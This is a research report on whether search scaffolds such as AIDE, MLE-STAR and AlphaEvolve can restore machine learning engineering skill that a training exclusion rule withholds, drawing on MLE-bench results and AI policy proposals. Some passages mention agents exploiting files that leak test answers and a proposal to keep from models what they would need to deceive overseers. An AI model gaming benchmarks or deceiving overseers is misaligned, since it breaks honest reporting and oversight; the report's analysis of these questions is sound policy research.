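# Can search programs at deployment restore machine learning engineering skill that training left out?

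## The exclusion rule, the skill it withholds and how that skill is measured

Machine learning engineering is the work of preparing data, writing training code, running experiments and improving a model's measured score. Engineers at AI companies do this work, and increasingly so do the companies' own AI systems, so one AI system can help build the next. Some writers on AI policy regard that loop as the main danger in AI development and want to keep the skill out of most models. Developers could try to do this with an exclusion rule, which keeps machine learning engineering tasks out of the reinforcement learning that trains a model to act as an agent. An agent pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

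Suppose a developer following such a rule trains a model on coding, browsing and office tasks, but leaves out every task in which the agent trains another model and is rewarded for that model's score. A user then connects the finished model to a program that requests an experiment, runs it and records the score. The program repeats this a hundred times overnight and keeps the best result. If this recovers most of the withheld performance, restricting training achieves little unless use is also restricted.

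### Training, environments and scaffolds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses whole attempts at a task. For example, the model might run commands, read their output and edit files before an automatic check gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

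In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same task and the training program compares them with each other. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive Aᵢ makes that attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Over many thousands of tasks, this builds habits, such as reading an error message before changing the code. A model that never attempts a certain kind of task builds no habits from it, although habits from similar tasks may carry over.

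The environment consists of the task description, the files and tools, and the procedure that computes the reward. For ordinary coding, it might be a software project with a bug and a set of tests, but machine learning engineering needs more equipment. *Athanor* (2026) describes an environment for agents that research post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining. Each agent gets a workspace on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), public training data filtered to remove overlap with the tests, a base model, and starter code for several training methods, including group relative policy optimization. The agent may rewrite the starter code, but it cannot see the held-out tests or alter the evaluator, the automatic procedure that produces the score. If a developer uses that score as a reward for the agent, the setup becomes a training environment of the kind an exclusion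 rule would forbid.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains machine learning research agents on environments that a program generates, so developers need not build such environments one at a time. According to the paper's discussion of social effects, agents of this kind could make research much cheaper, but malicious actors could also use them to develop harmful AI systems quickly.

A scaffold is the program around a language model, called the underlying model, that prompts it, runs its code and determines what happens next. *When Agents Train Algorithms* gives a simple example in which the scaffold prompts the model for code, runs the code in a Python console, obtains and runs code to evaluate the result, has the solution revised based on the output, and repeats. In a plain agent loop, the model alternates between actions and their results, and no outer program directs a search. A search scaffold,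 like the user's overnight program, produces many candidate solutions, scores them by running them and builds on the better ones.

A search program doesn't change the model's weights. It stores its results in text and files: the scores so far, the code of the best candidate, and notes that the scaffold copies into the next prompt. If the user deletes these and starts on a new problem, the model is exactly as skilled as it was before the search. An exclusion rule limits only what goes into the weights, so it doesn't prevent people from building search programs around the model.

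### What earlier proposals would withhold

The reason to withhold machine learning engineering in particular is that AI systems with this skill could help build more capable AI systems. The research organisation Forethought, in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, treats the ability to do AI research and development, which includes machine learning engineering and chip design, as the most worrying capability. Forethought argues that once AI fully automates this work, progress will probably be super-exponential. Systems that people can easily control would then soon give way to superintelligence, society would have little time to respond to the other changes, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, similarly worry that agents able to improve their own training code might raise the capabilities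 of frontier models much faster than human researchers could, and faster than anyone could learn to control the results.

Not everyone accepts the premise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Erdil and Barnett's 2025 argument that automating AI research and development alone would probably not accelerate AI progress. It also cites Ho and Whitfill's critique of the data and models used to study the question. This dispute affects whether an exclusion rule is worth having, but not whether search can defeat the rule, which experiments can address more directly.

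Two published proposals come close to an exclusion rule, and each would withhold something different. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* is a post on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk. In the simplest version of its proposal, the developer would delete LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites from the pretraining data, together with the machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. The aim is to remove documents that teach what a misaligned model would need to know to deceive its overseers, and has little to do with slowing AI research. Such a model would need to know that it is in training, how training works, how deployment differs from it and what the overseers look for. By the post's rough guess, deleting the two forums and the machine learning papers would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

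The proposal allows developers to fine-tune a model on alignment research, under close monitoring, once they have screened it and believe it is safe. The post also acknowledges that excluding machine learning papers might weaken the model generally, because training on them might help it much as training on code seems to help reasoning. One commenter objected that filtering out whole sites is too crude to bring much benefit.

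A model trained on such filtered text could still practise in thousands of environments that reward it for training models. Under an exclusion rule, a model may have been trained on every published machine learning paper but has never had that practice. Evidence about the effects of one restriction is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the other.

Forethought proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a high compute threshold and are intended to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train powerful systems for other purposes. Forethought sketches two ways to implement this. Under a permit system, a trusted company would accept oversight and promise not to try to improve the automation of AI research.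 The alternative has no permits and makes it illegal to produce, above the threshold, a system that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought considers the permit system more restrictive and the alternative riskier.

Forethought thinks enforcement looks feasible because few companies could afford training runs of that size, so inspectors could audit capabilities at intervals during training or even work inside the companies. The proposal doesn't list forbidden environments. A company with a permit might adopt an exclusion rule to keep its promise, but that is an extrapolation from the proposal. Forethought, which presents the note as work in progress, also warns that third parties might augment a permitted model into a prohibited one, which is the difficulty that matters most for this report. Its example is fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A search scaffold would augment the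 model without changing the weights, and an outsider would need only access to the model to try it.

Other advocates would restrict what research people are allowed to do. *Why a research ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends a ban on research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. It argues that one 2017 paper set off the whole development of large language models, and that another such advance might make it possible to train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Such a ban would apply to scientists whatever tools they used, but it would not settle what a developer may put into a model's training for other purposes.

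### Laws, bills and company policies

We found no law, treaty draft or company policy that excludes machine learning engineering environments from training. The closest measures restrict or monitor AI systems based on their size or capabilities.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which is still in committee in both houses of the US Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would forbid developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system above 10²⁵ operations of training computation until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. That pause would stop training in coding and office environments as well as machine learning ones. In the press release that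 Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar promised that the bill would also halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". An exclusion rule has a similar purpose, but it restricts the content of training, while the bill targets a capacity. The summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists prohibited systems and dangerous capabilities and has no provision about training content.

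Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides's office, describes a milder bill. It would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves, and would let evaluators request companies' internal figures on work completed without human review, but it would not exclude anything from training.

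Two company frameworks described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also take effect once the capability has appeared. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that a system would reach by compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Under its "Machine Learning R&D" category, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. An exclusion rule would act earlier and more cheaply, if it worked.

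No known experiment trains a frontier model under an exclusion rule either. The evidence has to come instead from older or smaller models, models trained with and without particular environments, and different scaffolds around the same weights.

### MLE-bench and the medal rate

Most of that evidence uses MLE-bench, a benchmark that Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The team began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by Kaggle's users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept the ones that resemble current machine learning engineering. Each task contains a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers private, so the team usually set aside a tenth of the public training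 data as a new test set.

An agent works alone for up to 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU and submits a file of predictions. It can check whether the file's format is valid as often as it likes, but the checking tool returns no score, so a search scaffold has to judge its candidates on data it sets aside itself. The rules also require the predictions to come from a separate model that the agent has built, not from the agent's own knowledge.

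The grading code then places the result on the leaderboard as if the agent had entered the original competition. The threshold for a medal depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

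The medal rate is the share of competitions in which the agent's submission would have earned at least a bronze medal, averaged over repeated runs. Evaluations normally use three runs on each of the 75 competitions, or 225 attempts, so one more medal raises the rate by less than half a percentage point. A rate of 100% would be very hard for a person to reach. Chan and colleagues counted only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

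A full pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and many research groups run only part of the benchmark. The tasks fall into three grades by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time: under two hours (22 tasks), two to ten hours (38) and more than ten (15). The 22 easiest form the Lite subset, which includes recognising dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares. Lite needs 158 gigabytes of data and the full set needs 3.3 terabytes, according to OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository. An agent's medal rate on Lite is usually much higher than its rate on all 75 tasks. The Lite rate is also noisier, since with three runs a single medal is worth about 1.5 percentage points.

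Every medal rate reflects both an underlying model and the scaffold it runs in. Chan and colleagues varied the two separately. They ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and the change of scaffold alone shifted its medal rate about tenfold. They then ran four models in the best scaffold. Comparing scaffolds while keeping the model the same can help measure what search adds to fixed weights.

The benchmark has defects that matter for an exclusion rule. Kaggle winners publish their methods, and a model can learn them during pretraining, which the rule does not cover. Chan and colleagues looked for an effect on GPT-4o and found none. Its familiarity with a competition's pages did not predict its score, and disguising the task descriptions left its medal rate almost unchanged (8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions). They do not guarantee the same for later models. Some tasks are also faulty.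 In the Lite task on requests for free pizza, one data field reveals the outcome, and OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can use it to get a perfect score without any skill. In three other Lite tasks, the median and best leaderboard scores are very close.

Kaggle competitions also differ from AI research. The competitions supply a clear problem, clean data and a metric to improve, but Chan and colleagues point out that finding the problem and the metric is often part of research. They still expect that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Search scaffolds need a clear metric to improve, so the benchmark probably overstates how much search would help in research.

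There are three views about the user with the overnight program. The first is that search makes up for the missing training, because a model that writes sound code can achieve most of what a specially trained model does if it gets enough attempts and a reliable evaluator scores them. The second is that the skill has to be trained, because models learn to choose promising experiments and learn from failed ones through reinforcement learning, and a search can only select among candidates the model can propose. The third is that general coding training already supplies the skill, so the rule withholds little that a search would have to restore.

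## The view that search makes up for missing training

A developer can get better results from a language model by using more computation to train it, or by using more each time someone runs it. If computation at run time can replace computation in training, a search program might restore a skill that training left out. Before the current search scaffolds existed, researchers had evidence that run-time computation could replace some training computation.

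Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on "post-training enhancements", their term for ways of improving a model after its initial training. Some let the model use a calculator or a web browser, some change the prompt, and some produce many answers and choose among them. The gains came from unrelated tests, so the team converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once it has the enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

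C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the enhancement is worth five times as much training. Most of the enhancements exceeded 5 and many exceeded 20. These five are the most relevant to search and retrieval:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Cost per use, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
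| Teaching the model to look up answers with a web browser | above 13 on a question-answering benchmark | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Searching a tree of possible programs and testing them | above 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | above 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Choosing which of thousands of candidate programs to submit | about 6 on a coding benchmark | about 0.45% | under 2 times |

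The tree search, Language Agent Tree Search, most resembles the overnight program. The underlying model writes code and tests it, and the scaffold uses the results to decide which branch to explore next. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, but it had only a few worked examples in its prompt and no search. Even at eighty times the cost per problem, the search costs a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model does. Davidson and colleagues therefore warned that many people who could never afford to train such a model could still extend its abilities. They suggested a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous.

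These figures are harder to apply when the missing training is practice at one particular skill. Under the definition, the extra compute goes into more general pretraining. A little practice might be worth more than a great deal of general text, so a search worth ten times the pretraining compute could still fall short of it. The team ran no experiments of its own and had little confidence in any single estimate, though it considered the estimates informative together. The gains it found from step-by-step reasoning were smaller with newer models and different tests.

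Other estimates of how much inference compute (the compute spent at use) can replace training compute vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 conclusion that a technique can cut either kind of compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference compute provides. By that estimate, search would need very little compute to substitute for practice. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which summarises Ord's argument, says the data behind it are thin. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to use longer outputs productively, so a model without it might waste the extra compute. An exclusion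 rule would still allow reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Measurements since 2023 don't settle whether search can make up for missing training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a tenfold compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models on three science and maths benchmarks, but developers had trained those models to reason, so the gain combines the effects of training and inference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, because some improvements to training methods help more at larger scales. If the same is true of scaffolds, a multiplier measured in 2023 may be badly wrong for a 2026 model.

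*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to AI research itself, scoring automated researchers by how efficiently they use the compute for their experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 improved on this measure as it spent more inference compute. A scaffold that made it think longer than its maximum setting cost 53% more in total and was 1.38 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18). Because the interval includes 1, the extra thinking may have added nothing.

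### How AIDE searches

AIDE, a search scaffold that the company Weco AI released in April 2024, applies the exchange of compute for performance to machine learning engineering. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, give the full algorithm. They treat the task as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of all possible programs and h(s) the score that the evaluator gives to program s, such as its accuracy on data the program didn't train on. The aim is to find

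s* = argmax h(s), over all s in S,

which is the program with the highest score. AIDE keeps its attempts in a tree. Each node is a complete program, and each link leads from a program to a revised version of it. One step runs as follows:

1. The search policy picks an earlier program to work on, or an empty file if it is time for a fresh start.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt from that program, a summary of earlier attempts and a short description of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.
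3. The underlying model writes a new program.
4. The scaffold runs the program and adds it to the tree with its score or its error log.

When the time runs out, AIDE returns the program with the best validation score.

The model's task in the third step depends on the operator. To draft, it outlines a short plan and writes a single-file program from scratch. To debug, it reads the error log and repairs the program while keeping the general approach. To improve a working program, it makes exactly one change, such as switching the optimiser, so that the new score shows the effect of that change.

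The search policy is a fixed rule in ordinary code. It prompts the model for drafts until the tree has a set number of them. After that, it prompts the model to debug any broken program that hasn't reached its repair limit, and otherwise to improve the best working program. The policy is greedy because it always builds on the current best program. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a node counts as functional if its program runs and produces a value of the metric, and as buggy otherwise. After each run, a language model is given the plan, code and output in a separate call to produce a report. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues also made AIDE treat a program as buggy if it produced no submission file.

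A plain agent loop keeps adding to the history in the prompt until it fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in. AIDE instead gives the model a summary with only the scores and settings of earlier programs and hints for debugging. The model therefore gets a series of small jobs and never has to plan a day's work or remember what it tried ten hours ago.

The following run is invented. The task is to identify plant species from photographs of leaves, and the policy asks for three drafts.

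| Node | Operator | What the new program does | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | Applies logistic regression to the colours in each photo | 0.61 |
| 2 | Draft | Trains a small neural network from scratch | error: array sizes don't match |
| 3 | Draft | Adds a new final layer to a pretrained image network | 0.78 |
| 4 | Debug node 2 | Corrects the array sizes | 0.72 |
| 5 | Improve node 3 | Retrains every layer of the network | 0.84 |
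| 6 | Improve node 5 | Adds flipped and cropped copies of the photos | 0.87 |
| 7 | Improve node 6 | Uses larger images | error: out of memory |
| 8 | Debug node 7 | Processes fewer images at a time | 0.86 |

AIDE would submit node 6. If the run continued, node 9 would also start from node 6, because the larger images in node 8 didn't help. AIDE would never return to node 4, even though a few improvements might have put it ahead.

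An experienced engineer might have begun with node 3 and reached node 6 in two more experiments. The search took eight attempts to reach the same program, and five of them contributed nothing to what it would submit. The underlying model had to have learned that pretrained image networks exist and that cropped copies of photos help, which it could have done from ordinary text in pretraining. The scaffold supplied varied starting points, made the model repair errors, and discarded what didn't work.

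### One model in three scaffolds

Weco AI first tested AIDE on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. With GPT-4 Turbo, AIDE beat 51% of the human entrants on average. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent using the same model, beat 32%, and a person directing ChatGPT beat 41%. Jiang and colleagues report that most tasks in the wider set of 63 competitions cost less than $1.50 in model fees at early-2024 prices. These competitions seem to have been easy, though. Chan and colleagues found that models of that period surpassed the human median on only about 10% of MLE-bench tasks, compared with half of Weco AI's tasks.

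The MLE-bench team's 2024 comparison is more informative because people outside Weco AI ran it. The team tested GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB, which let the model call tools in a plain agent loop.

| Scaffold around GPT-4o | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
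| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Invalid files explain little of the difference. Among valid submissions, about 16% from AIDE earned a medal, compared with 8% from OpenHands and 2% from MLAB. Persistence probably explains more. OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or its search tree had 500 nodes. MLAB also filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long. A general-purpose scaffold without these faults might have come much closer to AIDE's results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of tree search.

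The view that search makes up for missing training may not depend much on the source of the gain. If GPT-4o lost medals because it stopped too soon, a few lines of code that forbid stopping were enough to recover some of them. A model trained on long machine learning tasks might have learned to persist, whereas here the scaffold kept GPT-4o working instead. But the experiment didn't include a copy of GPT-4o with that training, so it measures what the scaffold adds but can't show how much of the missing training it makes up for.

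The choice of model also mattered. In AIDE, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview reached a medal rate of 16.9%, the best result of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B only 3.0%. Llama in the best scaffold did worse than GPT-4o in OpenHands. Jiang and colleagues also compared o1-preview with and without AIDE on the 22 Lite tasks, and AIDE raised its medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4%. The share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, but this explains only part of the gain, because the medal rate among valid submissions more than tripled. AIDE's developers chose this comparison, but it shows that search had a large effect on a model that already reasoned well.

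The MLE-bench team also measured the effect of spending more on each competition. If a model makes n runs at a competition and c of them earn a medal, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from these earns a medal is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The average over all competitions is called pass@k. With 16 runs of which 4 earn medals, a draw of eight succeeds 96% of the time. If none of the 16 runs earns a medal, the chance stays at zero for any k.

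GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one. This is good evidence for the first view, because repetition made up for the difference between an ordinary model and a stronger one that OpenAI had trained to reason. With eight attempts, o1-preview reached 34.1%. However, pass@k counts a success whenever any attempt would have earned a medal, and a user without the test answers may not know which attempt to submit. Also, if each o1-preview attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would earn one in about 77% of competitions. The lower actual rate suggests that o1-preview could win medals fairly often in some competitions but almost never in others, even with many attempts.

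Longer runs helped less than repeated ones. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours and up to 5,000 nodes, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours. The number of medals sometimes fell, because AIDE replaced a good submission with one that scored better on the validation data but worse on the test data. More hardware made no clear difference. The medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The team read several logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. A practiced engineer would presumably have used it, but AIDE has no operator for using a second GPU, so the idea had to come from the model.

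### The leaderboard since 2024

Medal rates have risen steeply since those experiments. OpenAI's public leaderboard for MLE-bench, as it stood in April 2026, includes these entries:

| Scaffold | Underlying model | Date of entry | Hours per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 24 | 22.4% |
| R&D-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 24 | 30.2% |
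| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 24 | 43.6% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 24 | 59.6% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | February 2026 | 24 | 62.7% (leakage) |
| Disarray | four models together | February 2026 | 24 | 77.8% (leakage) |

As a footnote explains, some tasks contain files that reveal test answers. For entries after 24 April 2025, the leaderboard marks those whose authors say their agent used such leaks. The two highest entries are both marked. The absence of a mark depends on the authors' honesty and on whether they noticed the leak. Besides the task about free pizza, OpenAI lists leaks in competitions on gesture recognition, smartphone positioning and kidney images. These four tasks out of 75 are worth at most 5.3 percentage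 points, while Disarray is 16.4 points above the best unmarked entries. The known leaks therefore can't explain most of its lead, though there may be others that nobody has reported.

Both the scaffolds and the models changed between entries in the table. R&D-Agent rose from 22.4% to 35.1% as its developers replaced o1-preview with newer models, and it achieved the later score in half the time. Newer models may also remember more about old Kaggle competitions. Gains from scaffolds are clearer where the model stayed the same. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent beat AIDE by about five points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Famou-Agent gained 16 points in eleven weeks, almost as much as the entire medal rate of the best agent of 2024. Famou-Agent's source code isn't public, so outsiders can't check what its developers changed.

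Even a gain on the same model is hard to use for predicting the effect of an exclusion rule, because the leaderboard doesn't record whether a model practised machine learning engineering in training. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did, Famou-Agent's 16 points show what search adds to a model with that practice, and a model without it might gain more or less.

Scores have continued to rise since then. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.2% on all 75 tasks within 24 hours. It reports a lead of 4.9 points over the strongest earlier result, but that comparison must leave out Disarray's 77.8%. The scaffold saves the whole workspace, including trained models and intermediate data, whenever the agent gets a new result. At certain points, such as when the context window is nearly full, the underlying model chooses whether to continue from the current workspace or return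 to a saved one. This leaves more to the model's judgement than AIDE does, since AIDE makes that choice by rule.

### Adding knowledge to the trials

AIDE can only try methods that its underlying model proposes. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed in *MLE-STAR* that models tend to propose familiar methods even when much better ones exist. For a competition on classifying toxic comments, for instance, models suggested logistic regression. On image tasks, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network design from 2015. This looks like a gap that practice would close, since a model that had trained hundreds of image classifiers would have learned which designs score well.

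MLE-STAR uses a web search to make up for missing training. The scaffold first retrieves four models that suit the task, each with a description and example code. The underlying language model writes a program using each one, and the scaffold scores all four programs. The scaffold then starts with the best program and tries merging in the others by averaging their predictions, until the score stops improving.

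The scaffold refines the program one component at a time. The underlying model first writes an ablation study, a script that changes or disables parts of the current program to measure how much each part matters. The scaffold then selects the piece of code with the greatest effect, such as the step preparing the input data, and the model tries four different plans for rewriting only that piece. It receives the scores of its earlier plans before proposing the next. If the best rewrite beats the current program, the scaffold keeps it. The scaffold runs this procedure four times, favoring pieces it hasn't yet worked on. Finally, the model searches for five rounds for the best way to combine two programs from parallel runs.

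On the 22 Lite tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a medal rate of 25.8% in AIDE and 43.9% in MLE-STAR. Its gold medal rate rose from 12.1% to 30.3%. The two overall medal rates each have a standard error of five to six points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The paper's headline comparison, from 25.8% to 63.6%, overstates the scaffold's effect because it also replaces Gemini 2.0 Flash with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash in MLE-STAR also did better than o1-preview, which had a medal rate of 36.6% in AIDE on the same tasks.

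Without the final combination of programs, the medal rate was 37.9%, so the web search, the refinement of single components and several automatic checks together account for about 12 of the 18 points. Nam and colleagues show why the checks matter with a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship, in which the model built input features from the answer it was supposed to predict. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 0.819 to 0.868, while accuracy on the test data fell from 0.803 to 0.734. A search that selects programs by validation score would have kept this one. MLE-STAR has the model inspect each program for such leaks before running it. Another check ensures that the program uses all the data. On a task about the properties of materials, Gemini 2.0 Flash loaded a table but ignored the files describing the atomic structure. The error fell by about 5% after the check made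 it use them.

Web access complicates the benchmark because MLE-bench forbids agents to look at other people's solutions, and many are online. Nam and colleagues had a language model compare MLE-STAR's programs with the Kaggle discussions and concluded that the programs were sufficiently novel. Their novelty hardly matters for the exclusion rule, since the rule removes no documents from the web and a user who wants a better model is free to copy a published method.

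### Practice at deployment

MLE-STAR suggests how search could make up for missing training even if the underlying model has never trained another model. Practice would teach a model to keep going after a failure, to test one change at a time, to watch for leaks in its data and to know which designs work. A person can write the first three habits into a scaffold, and the scaffold can look up much of what is known about designs. That leaves the judgement about which experiment to try next, and search replaces some of it by trying more experiments. Users don't need to write the scaffold themselves, because the source code of several on the leaderboard, including MLEvolve's, is public.

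*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. One base model performed very differently in different scaffolds, which the paper takes as a sign that scaffolding alone doesn't produce skill that carries over from one setting to another. That is a sensible reason to train the model, but the user with the overnight program needs only one scaffold that works.

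Some evidence also suggests that search can supply abilities that training can't put into a model of the same size. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to do without their scaffolds. The student models performed worse than their teachers, which were the same size but kept the scaffold. Larger students and longer chains of reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's mathematical explanation assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that circuits of fixed depth can't solve some problems, such as finding a route through a network (NL ⊄ TC⁰). If so, a model that answers after only a short chain of reasoning can't compute everything that a scaffold can by searching step by step. However, training a model to reproduce a scaffold's gains is different from giving it practice on machine learning tasks, and a model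 with that practice could use a scaffold too.

Search has sometimes outperformed specialists on tasks where an evaluator can score every attempt. Jiang and colleagues report that when METR, which tests AI systems, asked AIDE with o1-preview to speed up a piece of GPU code, AIDE produced a faster version than any of nine human experts managed in 64 hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later improved algorithms through a related cycle of rewriting and scoring.

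In its strongest form, the first view is that trial, error and retrieval give a model at deployment what practice would have given it in training. The user pays for search on each new problem, whereas a developer pays for training once, but a few dollars per problem would not deter users. If the view is right, a model trained under an exclusion rule and run in a good search scaffold should score about as well as the same model trained with the practice and run without search.

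## Evolutionary code search with fixed models

AIDE always builds on its best program so far, so it can spend a whole night refining an approach that could never win. Evolutionary search keeps many programs as candidates, including weaker ones that work differently. The best-known scaffold of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the scaffold improved code that Google's engineers had already tuned, including code that trains Gemini, Google's language model. The weights of the underlying models stayed fixed.

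### How AlphaEvolve searches

The user supplies a complete program and marks the parts that the search may change. The program can be crude, with functions that do nothing but return a constant. The user also supplies an evaluator, which can return more than one score. One step then runs as follows:

1. The scaffold draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
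2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. An underlying model writes edits. Each edit gives a passage of the parent program and its replacement, so the model can change a few lines in a file of hundreds.
4. The scaffold applies the edits, and the evaluator scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

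Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro share the third step. Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the slower Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The evaluator can save computation by starting with small, easy tests and dropping the programs that fail them. AlphaEvolve can still use about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate, because it needs only thousands of samples from its models.

The database combines ideas from two older methods for preserving variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by some feature other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. If b(s) is the cell of program s and h(s) its score, the entry for cell k is

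argmax h(s), over all programs s so far with b(s) = k.

A short program therefore competes only with other short programs and survives even when a long one scores higher. Island models split the programs into groups that evolve mostly apart, so one early success can't take over the whole database. With either method, the search might have returned to the small network that AIDE abandoned in the leaf-photograph example.

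### Results on Google's systems

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve's programs with code already in use:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How a kernel that trains Gemini divides up large matrix multiplications | Rule written by expert engineers | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| A kernel for attention, the core computation in most language models | Code that the compiler had already optimised | 32% faster |
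| The steps before and after that kernel | Code that the compiler had already optimised | 15% faster |
| How Google's data centres assign jobs to machines | Rule already in production | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |

A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a chip. For the first result, the search optimised for half of the matrix shapes that real users needed, and the team tested the new rule on the other half. The white paper says the search took days where engineers had needed several months, although Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) put the saving at weeks of expert effort.

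The scheduling rule is short enough to print. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

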